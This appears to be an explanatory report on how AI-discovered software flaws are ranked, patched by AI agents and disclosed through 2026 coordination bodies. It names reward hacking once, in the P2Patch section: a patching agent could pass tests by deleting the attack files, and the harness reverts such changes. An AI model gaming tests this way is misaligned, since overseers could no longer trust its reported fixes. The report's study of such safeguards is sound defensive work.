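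Some users report better results. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. This is Anthropic's account of a partner's opinion, and Cloudflare's engineers know their own code, so they can check findings much more easily than an outside firm could.

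Human checking still limits how quickly flaws are reported. Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through the firms by November. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic writes that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Garrity calculated in June that at the pace of the first 60 days, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the candidates it already had. The queue has grown since then. Between 22 May and 2 November, candidates rose by 14,947 and reports by 3,491, or more than four new candidates for each additional report.

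Anthropic's counts stop at the upstream patch, so they provide no evidence on whether owners install the patches in the right order.

### Severity, likelihood and known attacks

Owners and maintainers had tools for ranking flaws long before AI models started finding them. The most familiar is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The scorer records how an attacker would reach the flaw, whether the attack needs a login or a careless user, and how much it could harm the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. A fixed method turns these answers into a base score, and scores of 9 or higher count as critical.

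Two flaws in PHP from October 2026 are a good test case. PHP is the programming language behind WordPress and many other publishing systems, and the flaws let an attacker take full control of a server without logging in. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reported that nearly 70% of websites needed the update. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gave the flaws' CVSS score as 9.2, which is the same for a hospital's patient portal and a hobbyist's photo blog. CVSS has optional "environmental" metrics that let owners adjust the score to their own circumstances, but the security vendor Cogent writes that most organizations don't calculate them.

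The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead uses a statistical model, updated daily, to estimate the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit each published CVE in the next 30 days. If an owner has 1,000 unpatched flaws with a probability of 2% each, it should expect about 20 of them to be attacked somewhere in the world within a month. But it doesn't know which 20, or whether any of the attacks will target its own machines. A moderate flaw can have a higher EPSS score than a severe one if a tool that exploits it is already in circulation, or if attackers have easier options than the severe one.

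The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a simpler record, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. A flaw is either on the list or not. Since the list depends on evidence of attacks, owners get no warning from it before the first attack, but it helps them pick out a small group of flaws that attackers have exploited.

For PHP, it was hard to establish even whether attackers were exploiting the flaws. On 21 October, the day of the patch, Krebs reported that they already were, and Cloudflare had detected some exploitation. In the following days, other experts played down the danger because nobody had produced a working public exploit. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that two security companies announced successful exploitation and then retracted the claim. CISA added the flaws to the catalog on 26 October. When asked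 what CISA had seen, a spokesperson cited a rule that counts attempted exploitation as active exploitation, so a listing can mean that attackers are trying and failing. Alspach wrote that, as of 27 October, the feared mass exploitation had not happened.

EPSS and KEV are also both limited to flaws with CVE numbers, which matters more as AI finds more flaws. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of Anthropic's findings, but the findings had received only 230 CVE records. Unless many findings share a number, several hundred of the patched flaws have none, and an owner who ranks updates by CVE would never see those patches. Both systems also omit flaws under embargo, whose numbers aren't public yet.

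### One flaw in three organizations

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) brings in the local facts that the other tools omit. It is a decision tree, with no score to calculate: an organization answers a few questions and looks up the result. Its developers include CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives a version for organizations that install patches, with four inputs:

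- **Exploitation** is "none", "public PoC" (a working demonstration or a well-known method is available) or "active".
- **Exposure** is "small" for a local program or tightly controlled network, "controlled" for a networked service with some restrictions, and "open" for a system on the internet or a similar network.
- **Automatable** is "yes" if attackers can reliably automate the attack from finding targets to breaking in.
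- **Human impact** runs from "low" to "very high" and combines the possible harm to people with the harm to the organization's mission.

Each of the 72 possible combinations of these answers leads to one of four actions. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means putting all resources into the fix, even if that requires "pausing regular organization operations". In CERT/CC's example table, 42 of the combinations lead to "scheduled" and only three to "immediate", all of which involve active exploitation on an open system.

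Suppose a hospital, a bank and a small shop all run PHP. The hospital uses it for a public website through which other clinics refer urgent patients. An attack could lead to a death and would cripple some services, so human impact is high. The bank uses it for an internal loan-processing tool behind access controls. Without the tool the bank couldn't perform an essential function, but nobody would be harmed, so human impact is medium. The shop uses it for a stock-keeping program on a back-office computer that accepts no outside connections. The shop could manage with paper for a week, so human impact is low.

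The attack needs no login, so assume that attackers can automate it. CERT/CC's table then gives these results as the evidence of exploitation changes:

| System | Exposure | Human impact | No known exploit | Public exploit | Active exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital referral site | open | high | scheduled | out-of-cycle | immediate |
| Bank loan tool | controlled | medium | scheduled | scheduled | out-of-cycle |
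| Shop stock program | small | low | defer | scheduled | scheduled |

When attackers are actively exploiting it, the same flaw with the same score of 9.2 leads to three different actions. The table also shows why the argument over the PHP reports mattered much more to a hospital than to the shop. A hospital that believed the first reports of attacks would have stopped other work to install the patch, while one that believed the sceptics might have waited for its regular maintenance.

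These results also depend on attackers being able to automate the attack. If they could not, the hospital's result under active exploitation would fall to out-of-cycle and the bank's to scheduled.

Owners can also change an answer by protecting their systems. On 21 October, Cloudflare added filter rules to block attacks on the websites it protects. If such a rule reliably stopped the attack, the hospital could reclassify its site from open to controlled, and the result would drop from immediate to out-of-cycle. CERT/CC warns that the new classification holds only until somebody changes the rule. An agent that keeps checking the rule would be useful, because someone busy with the next emergency may not notice that it has gone.

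The hospital also needs to know what the patch itself might break, but the example tree has no input for that. Separate guidance from CERT/CC lists harmful side effects among the factors that owners should weigh. If installing the update could take the referral site down for a day, somebody still has to compare that risk with the risk of leaving the flaw unpatched, even when the tree's result is "immediate".

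Two organizations in identical circumstances can also reasonably disagree. CERT/CC lets each choose its own action for a given combination of answers, as long as it writes down the choice and applies it consistently. One team may schedule a repair that another does out of cycle. Two local agents can therefore rank the same patch differently even when neither lacks information.

### The rules for US federal agencies

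On 10 June 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian executive agencies to use a simplified version of this approach. The order, CISA's binding operational directive *BOD 26-04* (2026), doesn't cover national security systems or certain systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. According to ExecutiveGov, it replaced two older directives, including the 2021 one that established KEV.

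CISA's reasoning is that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack, and that agencies should therefore concentrate on the riskiest flaws instead of treating all of them equally. Four criteria set the deadline: whether the public can reach the machine, whether the flaw is on KEV, whether attackers can automate every step of the exploit, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations, which fit into a smaller table:

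| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on KEV, not exposed | next upgrade | next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not on KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| On KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensics |
| On KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + forensics | 3 days | 3 days + forensics |

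"Next upgrade" means that the agency can wait until the machine's next major upgrade or rebuild. By deliberately postponing some work, the directive makes the three-day deadlines much easier to meet.

"Forensics" means that the agency must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Restarting a computer to install the patch erases evidence held in its memory. CISA's accompanying guidance recommends collecting that evidence before patching, and doing both within 24 hours of the listing, according to the law firm Covington's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* in Inside Privacy. An agent rewarded only for speed would tend to patch first.

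The deadlines change when the facts change. If the PHP flaws were automatable, CISA's listing cut the deadline for an internal federal server from 60 days to three. Greig reported that CISA gave all civilian agencies until Thursday 29 October, three days after the listing, which matches the table's deadline for an automatable flaw with total control. A deadline can also get longer, for instance when an agency takes a machine off the internet.

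Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days, until 7 December, to start continuously identifying every machine that the public can reach. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) adds that agencies without an automatic feed to CISA must send it this information every seven days in machine-readable form. The directive binds contractors only through their contracts, which it tells agencies to review. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services, set the same 7 December date for its matching rules. CISA encourages everyone else to adopt the approach.

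### Who should do the ranking

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, doubts that a central body can set priorities for everyone. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, a critique of the new federal clearinghouse of that name, Moussouris argues that a single repair order from the center will sometimes be wrong for the hospitals, banks or government agencies that receive it. Moussouris considers two, and possibly three, of the four criteria in BOD 26-04 to be subjective and specific to each organization.

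The directive's text suggests a lower count. CISA publishes the answers on KEV status, automation and technical impact for every CVE, and leaves the agency to assess only exposure. CERT/CC sorts the criteria the same way. Technical impact is the best argument for a higher count. CISA defines it as control of the vulnerable machine, while CERT/CC defines it as control of the vulnerable software. If an owner runs a program in a sealed-off environment, an attacker might fully control the program but have little control of the machine, and CISA can't know how each agency has set up its servers.

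But even a single local criterion supports much of the argument. For six of the eight combinations of the other three answers, the table gives exposed and unexposed machines different deadlines. A center that knew everything about a flaw but nothing about the machine could set the right deadline only in the other two cases, both of which involve flaws on KEV.

The directive also sets deadlines without regard to what a machine is used for. A server that pays out benefits and one that displays a canteen menu get the same deadline if the public can reach both. That is tolerable in a rule that sets the latest permissible date, since an agency can always act sooner, but the rule would be a poor way to decide which server to fix first when there is time to patch only one that night.

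The obvious reply is to divide the work between a center that establishes the general facts once and sends them to everyone, and an agent inside each organization that adds the local ones. BOD 26-04 already works roughly like this, with people and scanners instead of agents. The PHP episode is a reason for a center to handle the general facts, because thousands of organizations should not each have to judge whether a security company's retracted claim counts as evidence of an attack. Moussouris also accepts part of this, writing that a clearinghouse could help by checking findings and merging duplicates before they reach maintainers. The objection is to a center that also dictates the order of repair.

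A local agent that already keeps the organization's inventory could also record which machines the internet can reach. Judging human impact requires someone who understands what the hospital does, but managers don't have to repeat that judgment for every flaw. They can decide in advance how much the referral site matters and revise the answer when the hospital changes how it uses the site. Conventional software can then look up the action for hundreds of notices a month, without AI. The most likely failure is a wrong input, such as a server that the agent lists as internal because nobody recorded that an engineer had opened it to the internet.

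A small shop with no security staff may have nobody to supply the local facts. A central default ranking is better for it than no ranking, even if the default is sometimes wrong. The shop could follow CISA's deadlines and assume that its machines are exposed, though it would then patch some of them sooner than necessary.

Even after the work is divided, a center must decide how to use its own limited resources. Suppose a clearinghouse has ten engineers to lend out during the PHP emergency. It can't simply send them wherever the local answer is "immediate", because SSVC measures harm relative to each organization's mission. If a two-person web shop runs its only sales site on its own PHP server, a successful attack could stop the whole business. That counts as mission failure, which makes human impact very high, and the result is "immediate", the same as for the hospital. Both answers are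 correct for the organization that gave them. To choose between the two, the clearinghouse would have to compare a lost business with a patient's life, which requires a judgment about the public interest that neither organization's ranking includes.

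## Fixes written by AI

Once an organization or a maintainer has decided which flaw to fix next, somebody has to write the fix. In Anthropic's campaign, most of the reported flaws were still waiting for a patch in November. AI models can write a plausible patch in minutes, which would shorten that queue if the patches were correct. A correct fix has to pass four tests, each harder than the last:

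1. The known attack no longer works.
2. The whole flaw is gone, including any route to it that the report didn't mention.
3. Everything else the program did before still works.
4. The maintainer accepts the change.

A computer can test a fix by repeating the known attack, but it can't confirm this way that the whole flaw is gone, because nobody has a complete list of possible attacks. A project's own tests rarely cover all of its normal behavior. A person who will have to deal with the consequences of the change decides whether to accept it.

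### A patch that stops only the known attack

Plexus-utils is a Java library that, among other things, unpacks archives. An archive gives a name for each file inside it, and in a name, "../" means "go up one folder". An attacker could use this to write a file outside the folder where the user was unpacking. In 2016 the project added a check. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, show why it wasn't enough. In simplified form, the old and new checks are:

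```
2016:  reject unless  path starts with  folder
2025:  reject unless  path starts with  folder + "/"
```

Suppose the folder is `/srv/in`. A file named `../notes.txt` would end up at `/srv/notes.txt`, which the 2016 check rejects because the path doesn't start with `/srv/in`. But a file named `../in_old/notes.txt` would end up at `/srv/in_old/notes.txt`, which the check allows because the path starts with those characters, even though the file is in a different folder. More than nine years later, the project added the slash, along with a step that first converts both paths to a standard form. Testing the 2016 patch only against the reported attack would not have revealed the flaw.

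Faulty fixes were common before language models could write patches. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined public records of 25,113 flaws with open-source patches. In 641 cases the first fix was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug. One Linux patch rejected most valid device names because its author had misread what a function returned.

Together these cases make up about 3% of the records, but they include only mistakes that somebody later noticed and linked to the original flaw. Iranmanesh and colleagues searched for such mistakes and found attacks that seemed to still work after the official fix for 40 of 101 flaws. They didn't choose the 101 at random, so the true rate of bad human patches is unknown, though it is probably well above 3%.

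### How an AI patching system works

Most systems follow roughly the same steps. The system first builds the vulnerable program in an isolated environment and runs the attack to reproduce the failure. For a library written in C, it usually adds a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program at an illegal memory access and prints a report. Some systems write a patch without a working attack, but they have no direct way to check whether the patch works.

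Next, the system looks for the cause. The sanitizer's report shows where the program crashed, which may be far from the mistake. If one function miscalculates a length and another crashes when it uses that length, a patch to the second function may hide the problem. The agent therefore searches the code for the origin of the bad value. Then it proposes a change, and conventional software applies it, compiles the program, repeats the attack and runs the project's tests. If any of these steps fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again.

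A more careful system also tries to break its own fix. It may feed the patched program large numbers of altered inputs, a technique called fuzzing, or ask another model to criticize the patch. In P2Patch, one agent writes the patch and another attacks the patched program. The next version of the patch must block every attack that succeeded. A separate program runs the attacks and decides the results. It also undoes any change the patching agent makes to the attack files, because the agent could otherwise pass by deleting them. A timeout or failed build counts as inconclusive, because a program that doesn't run will also appear to resist the attack.

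In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped the original attack. Some of these new attacks may be close variations on old ones, since the software didn't check how different they were. Iranmanesh and colleagues also tested the finished patches on attacks that neither agent had seen. P2Patch blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fixes block, compared with 78.1% for an agent that wrote its patch in one pass. P2Patch cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, up from $0.45 for the one-pass agent. The main runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so the results are weak evidence about how often the strongest models leave gaps.

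Finally, the system merges duplicates, so that one patch covers several reports of the same mistake, and submits the patch for review.

### What the tests have found

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 and patched 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each competition task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them.

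The total of 43 covers teams with very different results. *SoK* (2026), a detailed analysis of the contest, reports that 83.8% of the winner's patches were correct, compared with 31.7% and 23.3% for two other teams. Most of those two teams' bad patches came in bursts on one or two tasks. Maintainers would soon start ignoring an agent that sent them a burst like that.

The winner was Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech and several partners. In February 2026 its members at Georgia Tech tested ordinary coding agents on the 63 planted flaws, using ten combinations of agent software and model. For each flaw, the agent got the code, an input that crashed the program and the crash log, and had up to three attempts to pass the automated checks. The researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

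Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws and the weakest about 36. An older Claude model had fixed 33 in the same setting. However, 145 patches passed every automated check but were wrong, which works out to roughly a quarter of the patches that passed. Even for the best combination, it was about a fifth. The table shows why these patches were wrong. Its counts add up to more than 145 because some patches had more than one problem.

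| Problem | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behavior | 55 | added a needed check, but also skipped later processing |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the length calculation |
| Check too weak or missing | 28 | limited a memory request, but set the limit too high |
| Misused a function or data type | 15 | trusted a packet length that the attacker controls |
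| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 | allowed some remote lookups when the fix was to disable them all |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | reasonable but imperfect |

The largest group of faulty patches failed the test of preserving normal behavior, and most of the others left some or all of the flaw in place. The agents had the advantage of starting with an input that triggered the crash, and each combination ran only once. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the best score today is probably higher. Team Atlanta also found that when a model chose among the patches of several agents, the result was at least as good as the best single agent's, and three agents were usually enough.

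Harder flaws gave worse results. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password-manager company 1Password, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six recent flaws whose complete fixes needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. It classes 26.0% of the 6,080 patches analyzed as clean fixes. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior, and 53.9% left the flaw, added a new one, or both. Clean fixes made up 31% of patches when the prompt contained only checked information and 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the right fix. An agent that passes on a mistaken diagnosis could therefore do more harm than one that sends only the crash.

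These percentages are rough. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post very hostile to the company, points out that the two models under test also did the grading. According to the post, the study's paper reports that these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. 1Password has since acknowledged criticism that its default tool settings and cost limits may have limited the models' performance.

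AI patches sometimes work better than official ones. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes official fixes that failed to stop the attack, but some AI patches for the same flaws passed both attack and functional tests. In Apache InLong, a data-transfer system, some AI patches for a flaw disclosed in 2023 also closed a related hole that had gone unnoticed for more than three years, although the models had not been told to look for it.

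### Whether maintainers accept them

The largest study of whether maintainers accept coding agents' work, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened on popular GitHub projects. It identified 1,293 of them as related to security. Maintainers merged these less often than the agents' other requests and took longer to review them. The gap varied with the agent and the programming language. In the security-related requests, the agents most often did supporting work, such as adding tests, documentation or safer settings, so the study is only indirect evidence about how maintainers treat fixes for vulnerabilities.

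Rejection was linked more to complexity and long-windedness than to security topics. This suggests that an agent should send the smallest change that does the job and explain it briefly. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone and Camporese, 2026), people chose between two plausible AI patches for each of four real flaws. Apart from correctness, they preferred patches that came with a clear explanation, kept the original functions and looked easy to install. But a model can explain a wrong patch clearly, so a reviewer's preference can't replace the earlier tests.

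OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits have tried to earn maintainers' acceptance by having engineers work through the model's findings first. Projects choose to join their program, Patch the Planet, and an engineer starts by asking the maintainers what help they want. Engineers then reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity and prepare patches the way the maintainers prefer. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) states that engineers reviewed every security finding before it reached a maintainer, and that maintainers decide which patches go in.

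According to a later count from Trail of Bits, the program covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues. Its engineers had written 679 patches, of which maintainers had merged 472 (70%) and 207 were still open. Since the merged and open patches add up to 679, the tally seems to exclude patches that maintainers rejected, and the real acceptance rate may be lower. The remaining 1,376 issues are listed as awaiting a patch, but some may not need one, because the tally includes reports closed during triage.

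Some of the merged patches added tests or features instead of repairing vulnerabilities. Some maintainers also didn't need others to write patches for them. After Trail of Bits privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python networking library, its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

Patch the Planet is good evidence that maintainers will accept AI-assisted fixes from experts who have spoken to them first, but not that they would accept the same fixes from an agent working alone. Selected projects get a full week of an engineer's time, which would be hard to offer to thousands of projects at once.

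Getting a fix accepted is simpler when a company owns the code, as with Anthropic's business customers. Google now uses an AI agent to write several candidate patches for most flaws in its Chrome browser. A critic agent picks the best and sends it back for changes, other agents write tests, and a developer reviews the result. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security bugs fixed in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined.

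### When thousands of organizations install the same fix

Suppose that one patch in five is wrong in a way that automated checks miss, as with the best agents in Team Atlanta's test. If a thousand hospitals each installed a different patch, and the errors were unrelated, about 200 hospitals would get a bad one. If they all installed the same patch, there would be a one in five chance that all thousand got a bad one. The expected number of bad installations is 200 either way, but a thousand failures at once are much worse than 200 scattered ones, because no hospital can take another's patients, and an attacker who finds one way around the patch can use it everywhere.

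Writing many different patches wouldn't remove this risk, because models make the same mistakes. According to flyingpenguin, the 1Password study found that 248 of 783 patches for one Linux flaw contained the same off-by-one error (a count or limit that is wrong by one). Both models made this error, as did the kernel's maintainers in their first fix. The count came from comparing code rather than from the unreliable grades. The graders had caught only 24 of the 248.

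An incomplete patch can also lead its users to record a flaw as fixed when it isn't. When developers fixed a flaw in PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, they protected two places where it loads tools but missed an equivalent third one. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) notes that the remaining hole later got its own CVE number. Until then, an organization that had installed the update would have marked the flaw as closed. Staged release, covered in a later section, can catch a patch that breaks something, but it would be unlikely to reveal this mistake because leaving a hole open causes no outage.

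Wide adoption therefore justifies much stricter checking and also makes it affordable. P2Patch's extra rounds cost $1.64 per flaw, which is less than a cent each when split among a thousand hospitals. Human review costs more. *SoK* reports that checking two agents' patches for the 63 contest flaws took two person-weeks. No hospital would do that for itself, but a clearinghouse could do it once for everyone. It could also withhold some attacks from the patching agent and use them only to test the final version.

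### Older versions and abandoned packages

Many organizations run versions that the maintainers no longer develop, and a patch for the newest version often doesn't fit them. Qi and colleagues found 830 cases in which a flaw needed separate patches for different versions or related projects. These patches were often quite different, even though they fixed the same mistake. In 60 of the 753 cases with usable dates, more than 30 days passed between the first patch and the last. During that time, attackers could study the published patch and look for the same flaw in unpatched versions.

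An agent seems well suited to adapting a patch to an older version, since it can start from a fix that a maintainer has already approved. It still has to run the attack and the tests on the old version. Public records can also mislead it. The record for one 2023 flaw lists two patches but omits a database change made between them, and a program with only the listed patches could behave inconsistently.

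For packaged software, someone besides the original maintainer can often approve a fix. Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat have security teams that add fixes to the versions they ship. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) looked at flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing and found that distributions took a median of one day to ship a fix, the same as before. These teams had no access to the model that found the flaws. This is encouraging, but the finding covers only software that a distribution has chosen to maintain.

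An abandoned package may have nobody left to accept a fix or publish it under the package's name. An AI agent can still write a fix, but automatic updates won't deliver it. The manufacturer of a hospital scanner could add the patch to its own copy of the package and test it in the scanner. That test would show whether the scanner still works, but not whether the patch works in the hundreds of other products that use the package. The other manufacturers would each have to repeat the work or replace the package.

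Somebody could instead take over the package for everyone. Akrites, an industry project covered in the next section, is meant to be a maintainer of last resort. Users would then have to trust a maintainer they didn't choose. An attacker could also offer to take over an abandoned package and supply a working patch to appear trustworthy, so users would need a way to check who was making the offer before they switched.

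## Sharing unpatched flaws among many parties

In coordinated disclosure, very few people know about the flaw at first, often only the finder and the maintainer. Just before the agreed release date, an open-source project can send the finished fix to the "distros list", a private mailing list for Linux distributions, to give them time to prepare and test their own packages. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle describes this step in a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perron, 2026).

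Almost everyone else learns of the flaw on release day, at the same time as the attackers. Neither a hospital nor the manufacturer of its scanner can start work until then, and the manufacturer may need weeks to rebuild and test its product. Earlier notice would shorten the time they spend exposed. But each extra party that knows about an unpatched flaw might leak it, and a leak exposes every owner to an attack that no patch can yet stop. The risk may be tolerable with twenty parties, but mass remediation involves thousands.

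### How the chance of a leak grows

Suppose that each party told about a flaw has a 0.1% chance of leaking it before the patch is out, whatever the others do. One party keeps the secret with probability 0.999, and *n* parties all keep it with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

```
1 − 0.999^n
```

| Parties told | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
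| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | over 99% |

A coordinator that told 5,000 parties about a flaw instead of 20 could keep the risk of a leak at 2% only if each party were 1/250 as likely to leak, which would mean leaking about once in 250,000 embargoes.

The 0.1% is an assumption, and real leaks aren't independent. If 5,000 organizations read about the flaw on the same website, a single break-in there could expose it, however careful they all are. The table also covers only one flaw. In a patch wave, a hundred embargoes might run at once. With 20 parties in each, there is about an 86% chance that at least one leaks.

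The length of the embargo matters as much as the number of parties. If the 0.1% is the risk per week, 20 parties who keep a secret for 13 weeks have a 23% chance of a leak, while a thousand parties who keep it for one day have a 13% chance. This favors telling very few people while the patch is being written and many more just before its release. AI can therefore make an embargo safer by shortening it, even if nobody gets better at keeping secrets.

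A rough comparison of expected exposure can help decide whom to tell about an unpatched flaw. Suppose 10,000 owners run the faulty program, and a leak would come a week before the patch. The leak would expose all of them for seven days, or 70,000 owner-days. If telling one more party carries a 0.1% risk of a leak, it adds an average of 70 owner-days of exposure. Early notice that lets one hospital patch two weeks sooner prevents 14 owner-days, which isn't worth the risk unless a day of that hospital's exposure does at least five times as much harm as an average owner's. Early notice that lets a manufacturer protect 500 hospitals two weeks sooner prevents 7,000. By this estimate, the embargo should include the manufacturer but not most hospitals.

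A coordinator can still give the hospital details such as the release date and whether the update will need a restart, without disclosing the flaw. The hospital's agent could then book a change window and check that its backups work. Naming the product would help the agent more, but it would also tell an attacker which product to search for the flaw with an AI model. An agent that keeps the hospital's inventory current doesn't need the name in advance, since it can search the inventory within minutes of the release.

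### Publication starts a race

Even if nobody leaks a flaw, an embargo stops hiding it when the patch comes out, because attackers can find it by comparing the old and new code. In *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the companies behind Akrites, a coordination project described below, warn that attackers use AI to do this quickly. They therefore want to judge their success by how widely owners deploy a patch, not by its publication. An embargo gives maintainers and distributions time to prepare, but once the patch is out, owners still have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

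Owners can also lose that race without knowing it has begun. On 27 February 2026, a fix for a serious memory flaw went into the public code of Brotli, Google's open-source compression library. No release or security notice accompanied the fix, according to Zorz (2026), in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*. For eight months, anyone could work out the flaw by reading the fix, but owners had no new version to install.

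Brotli is included in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers, and the Node.js maintainers disclosed the flaw on 21 October. Fixed versions of Brotli came out at about the same time. By 27 October, exploits were available on GitHub, and the security firm ELLIO had recorded attempts to use one. Some Linux distributions were still preparing their packages, and three older lines of Node.js will never get a fix. Brotli is also in .NET, Envoy, FFmpeg and other widely used software, so an earlier, private warning could have helped many manufacturers and projects.

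All the attacks Zorz reports came after the disclosure. This is weak evidence, because someone may have used the flaw unnoticed before then, but it suggests that attackers still learn from public notices about flaws they had not found themselves.

### The bodies set up in 2026

AI models have greatly increased the number of flaws that people have to keep secret. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from around nine messages a month to roughly 70. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Governments and companies responded by setting up bodies to collect and sort the reports.

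| Body | Takes in | Checks and fixes | Sends on to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle (US government) | AI-found flaws from agencies and companies | validates, merges duplicates, ranks; engineers help with fixes | software vendors, agencies, operators of critical infrastructure |
| Akrites (Linux Foundation) | reports, each with a proposed patch, from members and other finders | tests the exploit and the patch, merges duplicates | the upstream maintainer, then the public |
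| Athena (Chainguard) | flaws that affect its customers | writes patches or workarounds | its customers, and Akrites |
| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | flaws in the package versions its customers run | prepares and verifies fixes | its customers, and Akrites |

**Gold Eagle** grew out of an order President Trump issued in June, Executive Order 14409. The White House announced it on 14 July (Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, 2026). The Treasury Department houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. Joining is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. At the launch, a senior official said that it was already taking in and validating flaws, but that its administrators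 were still creating a way to distribute them without leaks (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The leak calculation applies most directly to this distribution system.

Gold Eagle works through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. CERT/CC developed this platform in 2020 so that finders, vendors and coordinators could handle a case together. Companies should keep sending ordinary reports to VINCE, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. Gold Eagle adds the capacity to process AI-generated reports in bulk.

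On 17 September, CISA launched a successor to VINCE called VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself, and it planned to transfer its active cases over the following weeks. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) lists improvements including better triage, more automated publication of advisories and stronger support for cases with many parties. Carnegie Mellon had hosted the original system, which will keep the historical cases "for the foreseeable future", according to CISA, quoted in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026). The government built Gold Eagle around VINCE, so it presumably has to connect Gold Eagle to VINCE-NT or keep both platforms running.

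**Akrites** is the industry's main attempt to coordinate repairs upstream. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, launched it on 25 June with founding members that include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase. Its core is a shared response team staffed partly by engineers from the members. The team's director, Francis Perron, wrote in August that the team would validate each finding, remove duplicates and get a patch ready before any disclosure. Bigger projects with their own reporting procedures may be exceptions.

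**Athena** and **Lightwell** serve paying customers more directly. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, unveiled Athena in mid-June. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had used AI models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix". Lightwell started in May. IBM and Red Hat aim it at companies that need fixes for the particular versions of open-source packages they run. Red Hat's *Strengthening open source defense layer* describes the goal as stable, production-ready fixes. Athena and Lightwell may also supply workarounds where no patch is available, and Akrites plans to take reports from both and pass the fixes upstream.

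Banks also have the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), which pays for each shared repair once so that each bank doesn't have to do it separately. In a pilot, OSERA adapted fixes for older versions of four important Java frameworks and tested the whole process with three banks.

### What AI does and what people do

Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of Akrites, described its process to Poireault. Reports come from AI tools and other finders. Submitters must include a patch, which a model may have written. The response team ranks the reports using lists that members define, tests the exploit and the patch, and uses a model to help find duplicates. It sets the embargo according to the upstream project's policy. Engineers then contact the maintainers and submit the patch for review. Akrites publishes the details once the maintainers have accepted the patch and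 the embargo has ended.

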